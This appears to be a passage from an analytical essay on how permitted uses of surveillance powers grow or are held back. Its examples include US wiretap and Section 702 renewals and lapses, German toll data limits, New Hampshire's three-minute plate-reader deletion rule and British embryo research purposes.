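| Voters | Share | Install cameras? | Add face recognition and archives? | Later, remove everything? |
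|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose surveillance, or want only basic cameras but find them too expensive | 26% | No | No | Yes |
| Find cameras too expensive, but want full use of any that are bought | 18% | No | Yes | No |
| Want basic cameras and nothing more | 14% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Want the full system | 42% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 60% | 40% |

A single vote on the full system would have failed with 42 percent, but two votes produce it. The 18 percent who decide the second vote had objected only to the price, which the public has now paid. The 14 percent who wanted basic cameras have helped to bring about the result they like least. And the 55 percent rule, which made the system harder to introduce, now protects it from repeal. (A sunset clause reverses this, because the power ends if its supporters cannot win a vote.)

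Some of the growth in permitted uses fits this model. Immigration detainees, for example, were exempt from DNA collection only while the government objected to the cost. A school district whose police already have plate readers can use them to check where pupils live at almost no cost. Volokh adds that officials' experience running a system reassures voters who feared mistakes, and that its staff and beneficiaries want it to expand.

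General-purpose design makes adding a purpose even easier. Kornweitz gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds, which an employer can adapt to track attendance or check for face masks during a pandemic. Adding a purpose to such a system may take little more than a decision, and the system keeps the ability after the purpose is removed. But design does not explain why some users of a technology keep narrow rules. New Hampshire's police can buy the same plate readers as other forces, yet they must delete most records within minutes.

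Volokh's result also depends on the voters who object only to the price. Suppose instead that 30 percent want no cameras, 40 percent want basic cameras and 30 percent want the full system, and that everyone prefers basic cameras to the opposite extreme. The middle group can then vote with the full-system group to install basic cameras, and with the no-camera group to reject the full system.

Entries are also easier to remove when one owner writes the rules, because removal doesn't require a supermajority vote. Google deleted its list of banned applications in a day, and GEDmatch closed about 1.2 million profiles to police searches in a single revision.

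### Small changes and concentrated interests

Voters and legislators have little time, so they tend to ignore small changes or defer to institutions they trust. Volokh adds that journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series, and that anyone who fights a minor measure risks looking like an extremist. Congress added most wiretap crimes through short clauses in longer bills, which fits this account well. But deference would help a small removal just as much if those institutions asked for one, so it explains growth only if they mostly ask for additions.

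A hypothetical example shows how a crime might be added to a list even when the harm outweighs the benefit. A state with 10 million residents considers adding the theft of farm machinery to its wiretap list. This would save 2,000 farmers $250 each per year. Police would run five more wiretaps a year and overhear 100 people on each. If each person overheard suffers $2,000 worth of harm, the yearly harm is $1 million and the benefit is $500,000, so the state should leave the crime off the list. But the harm averages only 10 cents per resident. The farmers will send someone to the hearing, while hardly anyone else will bother to attend over 10 cents.

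Removing the crime from the list five years later would be harder still. By then prosecutors would have open cases that depend on it, so they would join the farmers in defending it. A legislator who proposes removing it can expect little credit and some of the blame for later tractor thefts.

Prosecutors can also benefit from entries they seldom use. Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, argued that definitions of crimes matter mainly because they empower prosecutors, whom he called the criminal justice system's "real lawmakers". Each crime added to a wiretap list gives prosecutors another ground to apply for a wiretap.

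This argument is weaker where someone represents the people who bear the burden. Maryland's public defender opposed wider genealogy searches, and digital-rights groups obtained logs showing how police were using plate readers. Volokh thinks such groups oppose even modest first steps partly because most voters will not keep track of the later ones.

### Powers that outlast a crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs attributes much of the growth of American government to emergencies. Officials take on new powers in a war or a depression, then give up many of them afterwards but keep the rest. Econlib, an online economics library, calls this a "ratchet effect". Higgs gives two reasons why some powers remain. The agencies and legal precedents created in the crisis survive it, and people who have lived with the new powers come to see them as normal. He gives more weight to the change in beliefs.

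Showing a ratchet requires evidence that government is larger after a crisis than it would have become without one, not just larger than before. Congress added computer hacking to the wiretap list six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the entry is still there. But Congress might well have added it within a few years anyway, as more crime moved online. The chemical weapons entry, added by the same law, is probably a better candidate for a ratchet, though nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the attacks.

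Higgs acknowledged in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008) that many economists reject his hypothesis. Some treat emergencies as outliers around a long-run trend. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Posner and Vermeule criticise the use of the ratchet to argue for strictly enforcing constitutional limits in an emergency, and question whether any mechanism drives the ratchet.

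A crisis does not always lengthen a list. In the early 1970s, Sweden let police tap the phones of suspected members of foreign terrorist organisations whom it wanted to deport but could not safely send home. This usually applied to no more than three people a year. After prime minister Olof Palme was murdered in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the power to Swedish citizens and other foreigners, but decided that further exceptions were "out of the question", according to Verfassungsblog. The limit held until after the September 11 attacks and the later bombings in Madrid and London.

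### Definitions that widen

Legislators accept an exceptional power because a word such as "terrorism" brings the worst cases to mind. Others then apply the word to milder cases, often for reasons unrelated to surveillance, and the power may then cover those cases too.

*Mission Creep*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier on his site Schneier on Security, argues that the meanings of "terrorism" and "weapon of mass destruction" have broadened in American law. In 2012 three anti-nuclear protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through a fence at the Oak Ridge nuclear weapons plant. Police arrested them for trespass, a misdemeanour. Prosecutors kept raising the charges and won convictions for what Schneier calls violent crimes of terrorism, although an appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions in 2015. Schneier also quotes the political scientist John Mueller, who understood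 the legal definition of a weapon of mass destruction to cover a grenade and even a maliciously designed child's rocket.

Schneier also warns that a 2008 law added weapons of mass destruction to the definition of foreign intelligence. But that law defines these weapons more narrowly than criminal law does, covering an explosive device only if it is designed, intended or able to cause mass casualties. A broad definition in criminal law therefore widens a surveillance power only if the surveillance law borrows it instead of writing its own.

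Swedish lawmakers widened the group of people the Security Service could watch, then loosened the test for choosing them. In 2007 they let the service use preventive surveillance against terrorism and certain other national-security crimes without the old requirement of a deportation order. The government argued that this had a precedent in the existing law on deportees. Looser rules on metadata, which covered ordinary crime, followed in 2012.

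Sweden's 2007 law required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An official evaluation found this hard to satisfy, since evidence that strong would usually justify a criminal investigation. From 2015 a "significant risk" was enough, and the threshold was lower still for people who belonged to or supported a dangerous organisation. But in 2019, after a ruling by the EU's top court, Sweden tightened its rules on metadata collection by moving the power to approve it from the police to prosecutors.

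### Were the lists too short?

The first version of a list is a guess about which crimes will need the power, and there is no reason to expect it to be right. The 1968 wiretap list, for example, could hardly have included hacking. If legislators start with a cautious list, as they probably should with an intrusive power, later corrections will mostly add entries. Additions also face opposition. Sweden's committees published their reasons, and Maryland's 2026 bill on genealogy searches stalled despite support from police and prosecutors.

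In *Rethinking Overcriminalization*, the law professor Brown makes the fullest case that criminal law also contracts. Legislatures reject proposed crimes every year and repeal old ones. Most states decriminalized carrying a concealed gun. Virginia abolished several little-used theft and fraud offences in 2004, along with the crime of jumping from a railway carriage. When Brown wrote, more than half the states had recently made some sentences more lenient. New York moved many domestic violence cases out of the criminal courts in 1962, and states later returned to treating them as crimes. Brown calls this "a pendulum rather than a one-way ratchet".

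Many of Brown's examples resulted from lobbying or the prospect of savings, which are usually absent for entries on wiretap and DNA lists. The National Rifle Association campaigned for concealed guns, retailers lobbied for Sunday alcohol sales, and lighter sentences saved states money on prisons. People who may one day be suspected of passport fraud have no lobby, and an unused entry costs the treasury nothing. Brown's evidence shows that legislatures can remove entries and suggests why they seldom remove them from wiretap and DNA lists.

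If Stuntz is right about prosecutors' power, an unused entry can still do harm, because the next prosecutor can use it even after 20 years. This weakens the argument, open to defenders of the lists, that unused entries are harmless and nobody needs to remove them. Brown makes a similar argument about outdated crimes, which elected prosecutors mostly ignore. Exaggerating the danger can also do harm, because, as Volokh points out, people who fear a long list may vote against a short one they would otherwise have found useful.

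The way researchers choose cases can also make growth look more common than it is. If 20 of a hundred permitted-use lists grew, 75 stayed the same and 5 shrank, a researcher looking for examples of function creep would find the 20 that grew and might conclude that lists always grow. The term itself encourages this because it only describes systems that expanded. Wiretap law, DNA databases and plate readers attracted so much study partly because they expanded, so they are weak evidence of how often lists in general grow.

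*Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) argues against treating growth as automatic. Denmark opened its police DNA database in 2000 for people charged with serious crimes such as murder and rape, and the law did not allow police to store a burglar's profile. But police on Bornholm noticed that they could store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. A new laboratory method could get a DNA profile from traces of saliva, so they collected cigarette butts and drink bottles burglars had left. When they charged someone with burglary, they compared that person's DNA with the stored traces but did not store the person's profile. One match led to a man whom they charged with 44 burglaries and thefts.

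Other districts copied the method, and by 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered all the other profiles in the database. Parliament changed the law in 2005 to let police store the profiles of burglars and most other people charged with crimes that carry prison sentences.

Bøge and Lauritsen contrast this with an EU plan to link national DNA databases by August 2011. Some countries had no database, laboratories recorded different parts of the DNA, and home-grown software could not exchange data. The network was still only partly working in 2017, and Denmark had not fully joined it.

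Both cases suggest that expanding a list takes work, but the first shows that it can take little when a police force has a problem to solve and the law has a gap. The EU plan stalled over software, politics and money, but these obstacles did not remove any existing permitted use.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two views predict different things about removals, failed proposals and the use of new entries. Most of the evidence needed to compare them is missing.

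| Evidence | If lists grow whether or not they need to | If legislatures are correcting short lists | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | Rare, even for outdated entries | Regular, once a crime fades or a power proves useless | A full record for the US wiretap list, with no crime removed; examples from Brown, but no rate |
| Use of new entries | Many never used | Most used within a few years | Wiretap reports that count only the most serious offence |
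| Failed proposals to add | Few, or repeated until they pass | Many, with no later return | Scattered cases in Sweden and Maryland |
| Proposals to remove | Hardly any | Some in most sessions | Apparently no count |

The wiretap record favours the first view on removals, but it covers only one list. Brown's repeals come from many states, but he selected them to show that repeal happens, so they have the opposite bias to studies of creep. Stuntz's figures, which Brown cites, show that over about 150 years the number of offences rose from 170 to 495 in Virginia and from 214 to 535 in Massachusetts. Legislatures there added far more crimes than they repealed, but the totals do not show how many additions answered a real need.

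In 2003, Volokh called for case studies of situations where a slippery slope seemed plausible but didn't happen. Researchers could also avoid the selection problem by choosing lists before looking at their history. The U.S. Code has notes on the amendments to each section, so someone could draw 50 lists from it at random and count the entries Congress added and removed, though nobody seems to have done so.

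## Expiry dates and forced renewal

A power with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless its supporters win a vote in the legislature to renew it, so its opponents only have to block renewal.

Expiry dates matter most when a few leaders decide what comes to a vote. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators want to keep a surveillance power unchanged. Another 35 want to require a warrant, and would rather lose the power than keep it as it is. The other 20 want to abolish it. A warrant rule would pass with 55 votes, but the leaders belong to the 45 and never schedule a vote on it. With an expiry date, they must schedule a renewal vote or lose the power. Unchanged renewal then fails with 45 votes, but renewal with a warrant rule can pass with 80, because the 45 prefer it to losing the power.

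In practice drafters let some work continue after the date, which weakens the pressure.

### Section 215 and the word "relevant"

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly sits in secret, for orders to obtain business records. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the earlier rule covered only four kinds of business (transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms) and required specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 replaced the list with "any tangible thing".

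When Congress renewed the section in March 2006, it limited the power to records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Two months later the court accepted the government's argument that the phone records of almost everyone in the country were relevant to terrorism investigations, because analysts could find a suspect's unknown contacts only by searching the complete set. That ruling was the legal basis for the largest use of the power, which required phone companies to hand over the numbers, times and lengths of all calls every day, but not their content.

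An NSA analyst could start with a suspicious phone number and follow its contacts for three steps. If each person is in touch with 100 others, the first step reaches 100 people, the second 10,000 and the third a million.

Congress renewed the section again in 2010 and 2011, while the court's interpretation was still secret. The public learned of it in June 2013 from newspaper reports on documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the collection went beyond what the statute allowed, because a reading of "relevant" that covers every call sets no limit. According to Fox News, the court put its ruling on hold while Congress debated.

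Section 215 then expired for a day. ZwillGen's *Three Provisions of PATRIOT Act Expired* (2015), a law firm's note from that day, called the lapse the first surveillance rollback since the 2001 attacks. Congress restored the section in the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection and required each order to name a specific term, such as a phone number. The expiry date forced Congress to vote within weeks of the ruling and kept leaders from simply leaving the law alone, although it had not exposed the programme.

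The section expired again on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a three-year extension with modest reforms, but EFF, other groups and four senators pressed the Senate for a proper debate and amendments. The two chambers never agreed on a text, and Congress has not restored the section.

The FBI may still use the expired Section 215 powers in investigations that began before the expiry date, or into offences that began or occurred before it. The New York Times pointed out that the bureau has open-ended investigations into Al Qaeda, the Islamic State, and Russian and Chinese spying, so the exception could last for decades. For newer cases, the old list of four kinds of business applies again. The Department of Justice told Congress that the FBI had not used the expired powers in newer investigations or relied on the president's own authority to collect the same material.

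The lapse seems to have reduced use of Section 215. Fox News reported that the FBI used it about 200 times a year around 2015. In 2025 the court issued only three business-records orders, all under the exception. But those three orders brought in 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, compared with 5,421 from six orders in 2023. The FBI can also demand some phone and internet records by national security letter, which needs no judge's approval and which the lapse did not affect, as PBS noted in 2015.

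### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The surveillance court approves certifications for up to a year, each naming a category of intelligence. The agencies then choose the targets without a separate court order for each person. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages that targets send to Americans.

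Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an expiry date at the end of 2012, and has set a new date at each renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes most of the changes.

| Renewal | New expiry date | What it added | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
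| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Nothing | Nothing |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Little | Court order to read the results of some FBI criminal searches; collection of messages that only mention a target barred unless the government notified Congress |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Drug trafficking as a purpose; more companies that must help; checks on foreign travellers | FBI searches solely for evidence of crime banned, with exceptions; approval needed for searches about Americans; collection of messages that only mention a target banned outright |

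The Senate voted down every amendment in 2012, including one asking for an estimate of how many Americans' messages the agencies had collected. Congress missed the 2023 deadline and extended it by four months through a clause in the annual defence bill. In April 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

The drug clause in effect added an entry to a permitted-use list. Until 2025 the court had approved certifications for foreign governments, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The government then applied for a fourth subject, drugs. The court refused in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans, and approved a corrected version in April. Only those two agencies may receive the drug data for their own use.

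### Searching the data for ordinary crimes

The FBI is both an intelligence agency and a police force, so it used to search Section 702 data for evidence of crimes unrelated to national security. The 2018 renewal required a court order before agents read the results of some of these searches, but the FBI apparently never obtained one. The 2024 renewal dropped that rule and banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Agents may still run such searches to prevent death or serious injury, or to find material that the government must preserve or hand over in a court case, including evidence that helps a defendant.

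The table combines ODNI's figures with the 2022 count in *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet. ODNI's reporting years run from December to November.

| Year | FBI search terms linked to Americans | Crime-only searches for court cases | Crime-only searches whose results agents opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | – | – |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 17 | 21 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 113 | 114 |
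| 2025 | 7,413 | 1,081 | 245 |

The first column counts distinct terms, such as a name or an email address, so one person may account for several. It also overstates the total somewhat, because when agents run a batch of 50 terms and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. But Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the real number could be much higher.

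The total fell by about half before the 2024 law passed, and ODNI says the law partly codified changes the FBI had already made. Fear of losing the power may therefore have reduced the total as much as the renewal itself did, though the two effects can't be separated using these figures.

Crime-only searches rose ninefold in 2025, to 1,081, but all of them were for court cases, which the law allows, so the rise doesn't show that the ban failed. ODNI says such searches rise and fall with the number and type of prosecutions. The FBI reported none made to prevent a death or injury. The government did not give notice in any criminal proceeding from 2023 to 2025 that it would use evidence from Section 702.

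### The lapse of 2026

President Trump wanted an 18-month renewal of the power, which was due to expire on 20 April. The House voted down both that and a five-year version, and Congress extended the power only to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Republicans who wanted stronger privacy rules had defected. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate declined to take up (The Washington Times, 2026). The next day both chambers agreed on another short extension, which passed the House by 261 votes to 111 and moved the expiry date to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

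That extension did not produce a deal either. Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead ODNI temporarily (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On 5 June, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block a renewal (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). A House vote then failed too, and Section 702 expired for the first time.

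Collection did not stop, because court orders and demands to companies remain valid until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. In March, the surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection, which the Brennan Center calculates will run until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that some lawmakers feared companies would go to court and stop handing over data in the meantime, but that people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail.

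If Congress does nothing by March, agencies that want a foreigner's messages from an American company will generally need an individual court order, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court's individual orders covered an estimated 606 targets in 2025, so the agencies could not cover 350,000 targets that way. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to identify what it would lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order could undo much of what the sunset clause was meant to achieve.

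By early December 2026 Congress had not restored the Section 702 surveillance power or agreed on how to do so. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director had asked for its return. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress takes over. Supporters hoped to attach it to the defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, opposed renewal without major reforms such as a warrant rule.

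The nine months of continued collection meant that supporters could let the June date pass without losing any intelligence. Baratta (2026) observes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the real pressure on them comes from the March deadline, when a Democratic majority that would probably reform the law will be in office. Supporters therefore have a reason to hurry now, and their opponents have a reason to wait.

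### Europe's temporary exception for scanning messages

The EU put an expiry date on an exception to a privacy rule. In December 2020 its rules on confidential communications began to cover web-based email and messaging services, which made it unclear whether companies that voluntarily scanned messages for child abuse material could legally continue. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU for some months. A regulation adopted in July 2021 allowed companies to resume, but only until 3 August 2024, by which time lawmakers expected to have a permanent law.

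Governments and the European Parliament had not agreed on a permanent law, mainly because they disagreed over whether it should make companies scan, and whether that should include encrypted messages. In 2024 they extended the exception to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a further extension to April 2028. Lawmakers appear not to have agreed on an extension in time, so the exception seems to have lapsed in April 2026.

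The regulation also required companies to report on their scanning. The Commission's first review, in 2023, found the data too patchy to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, because companies had counted different things. The expiry date gave lawmakers a reason to ask for evidence, but they had not specified in enough detail what companies should report.

### How often temporary laws end

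No general renewal rate exists for surveillance powers, but some groups of laws can be traced in full. The USA PATRIOT Act put expiry dates on 16 of its surveillance provisions, and none of them ended at its first expiry date. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006. The other two, Section 215 and a power to follow a suspect who keeps changing phones, were renewed several times and lapsed in 2020.

A lapse can also be temporary. In 2001, Canada set a five-year limit on two anti-terrorism powers, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning before a judge. Parliament voted against extending them in 2007, then brought both back in 2013.

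American states applied expiry dates to government agencies, starting with Colorado in 1976. Within about five years, 36 states had sunset laws that would abolish agencies unless legislators renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and a sunset clause requires them whether or not anything ends.

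Scholars disagree about how useful expiry dates are. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary laws suit new and poorly understood risks, because legislators can decide again once they know more. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, who studied Australia's anti-terrorism laws, argued in 2012 that an expiry date does little unless the law also requires a serious review before the vote. Rebecca Kysar, writing about American tax law in 2006, argued that expiry dates let politicians collect support from the same interest groups each time a tax break comes up for renewal.

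Kysar's argument applies only partly to surveillance. A company notices immediately when it loses a tax break, whereas people affected by surveillance seldom know that they are. But intelligence agencies do resemble the interest groups she describes, because they come to every renewal with a clear request and more information than anyone else involved.

### Renewals as occasions for additions

Critics object that must-pass bills attract additions that would struggle to pass on their own. Their best example is the 2024 renewal of Section 702, which extended the duty to help with surveillance to "any other service provider" with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except for places such as hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Goitein told Congress that the government could now compel "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations to help. The same law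 added the drug clause.

A fact sheet from Himes, who supported that law, says it made more than 50 reforms to protect civil liberties and improve the FBI's compliance. That total is a poor measure of how much the law changed, since a training course and a ban each count as one reform. But the law did place real limits on crime-only searches, and Congress might not have passed them if Section 702 had been permanent.

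The criminal wiretap list has grown without an expiry date, so growth does not depend on renewals. But Congress has never had to give anything up to keep that list. Two renewals of Section 702 and the 2015 renewal of Section 215 extended the powers with new limits. In this small sample, expiry dates did not stop additions but did make restrictions more likely.

The second reply is that renewal fights bring out information. Most of the official numbers on Section 702 exist because of them. ODNI traces its statutory reporting duties to laws passed in 2015, 2018 and 2024, each of which renewed an expiring power. The FBI's figures on crime-only searches come partly from the 2024 law.

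Yet a renewal does not force the government to disclose important rulings by the surveillance court. Congress renewed Section 215 twice while the court's interpretation of "relevant" was secret, and the public learned of that interpretation from a leak. In April 2026 the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to publish the court's March order within 15 days so that it could inform the debate, but the order was still secret in December.

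Putting the renewal into the defence bill would remove much of the remaining pressure. More than 25 groups, including EFF, wrote to Congress on 12 November opposing the plan (Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026)). A legislator who wanted a warrant rule would have to vote against military pay and equipment to get one. In the example of the 100 legislators, most of the 35 would probably vote for the bill, and the power would be renewed unchanged.

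## Closed wording, deletion rules and amendment procedures

An expiry date forces legislators to review a list. Some lists without one have lasted for decades because their wording leaves little room for new uses, or because changing them takes a full act of a legislature. Deletion rules instead remove the data that a new use would need.

### Germany's toll data

In 2002 Germany passed a law charging heavy lorries for using its motorways. The toll system records each lorry's plate and route, and the place and time of payment. Inspectors' records can also include the driver's name and a picture of the vehicle, so the data could show where a particular driver has been.

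The first version of the law had apparently closed wording, allowing use of the data "exclusively" for tolls. In August 2003, however, after the theft of a container lorry fitted with a toll device, a local court in Gummersbach read the limit narrowly and ordered the seizure of the toll data. According to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, parliament added a sentence in 2004 at the suggestion of the federal data protection commissioner. In translation, it reads: "Transfer, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions is unlawful."

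Even with the word "exclusively" in the toll law, a judge could think that another law prevailed over it. German data protection law let public bodies pass on personal data for criminal prosecutions, and the code of criminal procedure gave investigators general powers to gather evidence. The new sentence, from 2004, rules out that reading. Singapore's 2021 law on TraceTogether data overrides other laws in the same way.

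Calls to open the data to the police began within about a year. In 2005 prosecutors investigating a driver who had used a lorry to kill someone could not use the toll records. The research service concluded that the ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only way to solve a murder, but found no sign that this was such a case. It added that courts may not interpret a statute against its wording and the legislature's clear intention, even to keep it constitutional, so only parliament could give the police access. It also suggested that parliament consider bringing the rule closer to general data protection law, which would have allowed this.

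A German federal interior minister told the news agency dpa that his ministry was drafting a bill to lift the ban on using toll data for other purposes. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, objected in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that nobody used the data for anything else. The murder of an 18-year-old schoolgirl prompted similar calls, which the group opposed in *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*.

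In June 2017 Guido Wolf, the justice minister of Baden-Württemberg, proposed using toll data to track suspects after serious crimes. His counterpart in Rhineland-Palatinate, Herbert Mertin, objected that the state had sworn to use the data only for billing and that "someone wants to break this promise" (DW, *Traceable on the autobahn?*, 2017). Wolfgang Kubicki, a deputy leader of Mertin's party, the Free Democrats, called the plan unconstitutional. That argument has some support in a 1983 ruling on the national census, in which the Constitutional Court required legislators to define precisely how the state may use data that people are forced to provide. The court might still allow a narrow exception for murder.

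Parliament has amended the toll rules several times without giving the police access. A Bundestag committee report describes changes on using toll data for statistics and as evidence when the authorities claim unpaid tolls or impose fines. A 2023 Bundestag bill proposed allowing the use of pseudonymised toll data, in which codes replace details that identify a person or vehicle. The Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), the federal law gazette, published a further amendment on 1 December 2025. According to the Bundesrat (2025), the bill behind it gave officials a legal basis for using data to check drivers who log in with a phone app. Most of these uses serve the toll itself, but the use of statistics and pseudonymised data goes slightly further. A lorry that makes the same unusual trip every week may still be recognisable in pseudonymised data.

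The toll law, however, restricts only the toll data, not the police's other powers. In 2021 parliament allowed investigators to use their own plate readers to look for suspects in serious cases, for a limited time and at limited places. They must immediately delete plates that match nothing. Police therefore gained part of what they had wanted from the toll cameras without any change to the toll law.

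### New Hampshire's three minutes

New Hampshire began by prohibiting automated plate scanners except as an older law on highway surveillance allowed. The state legislature's *Senate Bill 41* (2007), which imposed the ban, also added an exception to that older law for the security of three bridges in Portsmouth.

In January 2014 the New Hampshire House voted 250 to 97 to reject a bill that would have let police use license plate scanners, as Government Technology's *New Hampshire Axes License Plate Reader Bill* reported. Supporters had pointed out that the scanners would keep plates for only three minutes. The House then voted 214 to 135 not to consider the subject again that year, according to NHPR's *N.H. House Rejects License Plate Scanner Bill* (2014).

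Two years later the legislature replaced the ban with a law permitting some uses. The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* lets officers "only" use plate readers to identify vehicles for nine purposes. This closed list includes stolen cars, missing people, suspended licences, major crimes and any vehicle registered to someone suspected of a motor vehicle violation. On purposes alone, New Hampshire is more permissive than Washington, which limits police to felonies and gross misdemeanours.

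The deletion rule is the stricter part of the law. Police may not record or transmit plate reads anywhere and must destroy them within three minutes. If an alarm led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast, they may keep the record until the court case ends. They may not use or share plate data for any purpose outside the list.

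In an invented example, a license plate reader on a patrol car scans 2,000 plates an hour, eight hours a day, and none of them matches a hot list.

| Deletion after | Plates in storage |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 100 |
| 30 days | 480,000 |
| 180 days | 2,880,000 |

Suppose the police chief wants to know who parked near a protest last week. The purpose list forbids this search however long plates are kept. But if the system has 480,000 plates stored, an officer can type a false reason, a judge can order the data handed over, or the legislature can add protests to the list and make last week's records searchable. If plates are deleted after three minutes, none of them can recover last week's records, and a new purpose would apply only to cars that pass after the change.

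In the Gummersbach order, the German court could reinterpret the word "exclusively" because the toll data still existed. German law generally requires prompt deletion, but it lets the authorities keep some toll data for three to six years to run the system and check payments, so the protection of those records depends on the law's wording.

Deletion prevents some searches that the permitted-use list allows. New Hampshire's list lets police look for vehicles involved in shootings, but if a witness remembers a grey van the next morning, there are no records to search. The ninth purpose, finding cars near a recent crime, is of little use unless a patrol car is already there. The ACLU's *How to Pump the Brakes* argues that police can check a plate against a watch list in seconds and do not need a record of everyone's trips to doctors, religious services and political gatherings. Such checks can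 help find a stolen car, but not a van that a witness first mentions the next day.

Deletion also does not limit live alerts, because three minutes is enough time to stop a car. One of the nine purposes is finding vehicles registered to a person with "an outstanding warrant". The text does not require a criminal warrant, so an officer could argue, as under the Arizona bill, that ICE's civil warrants count.

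Legislators have tried to change the law in both directions. The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 577-FN* (2017) would have added restrictions, but the House rejected it in March 2017. The New Hampshire General Court's *Senate Bill 428-FN-A* (2024) would have let police keep records for 180 days instead of 3 minutes, or 86,400 times as long. It would have left all nine permitted purposes unchanged, so a count of purposes would not have shown the expansion. The bill would also have deleted the rule that a match alone does not justify a stop. A Senate committee voted 5 to 0 to send it for further study, and the Senate agreed in February 2024.

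The 2016 act would have repealed the whole section on 1 January 2027, ending the permission and its limits, including the three-minute rule. Supporters of the restrictions therefore had to win a vote before that date to keep them, though the older ban on highway surveillance might have filled some of the gap. The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1059* (2026) cancelled the repeal. It passed both committees unanimously, and the legislature's record shows that Governor Ayotte signed it on 28 May 2026.

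New Hampshire's law on plate readers is narrow, although NHPR's *As states seek to rein in Flock license plate cameras* (2026) described the state in September as a model for others. The New Hampshire General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device* (2016) defines a reader as a device mounted to a vehicle and operated by an officer. A fixed camera on a pole falls outside that definition, so the three-minute rule may not apply to it, though the ban on highway surveillance might. Matherly (2026), in *Monitor Investigates*, found at least three poles with Flock listening devices near the men's prison in Concord. The law does not cover these devices because they detect sound, not number plates.

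### Embryo research in Britain

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 offers a comparison from outside surveillance because it lets ministers extend a list it contains but not a limit it sets. Research on a human embryo requires a licence from the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which may grant one only if the research is necessary or desirable for a listed purpose.

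The original act listed five purposes: treating infertility, understanding congenital disease, understanding miscarriage, improving contraception, and detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation. It also allowed "such other purposes as may be specified in regulations". A minister could therefore propose a new purpose, and each House of Parliament would vote on it once, without being able to amend it.

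Ministers used that power after scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The five purposes did not clearly cover research into how such cells might repair diseased tissue, and an expert group led by the chief medical officer recommended allowing it. The Commons approved the regulations by 366 votes to 174 in December 2000. In January 2001 the Lords rejected an attempt to delay them, by 212 to 92, and they took effect that month.

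The UK's 2001 embryo research regulations added three permitted purposes: increasing knowledge about how embryos develop, increasing knowledge about serious disease, and applying that knowledge to treatments. The last two extended the list from human reproduction to medicine in general. This changed the kind of research the list covered, but it was hardly function creep in Koops's sense, because Parliament debated it openly. In 2008 Parliament wrote the added purposes into the act itself and kept the power to add more.

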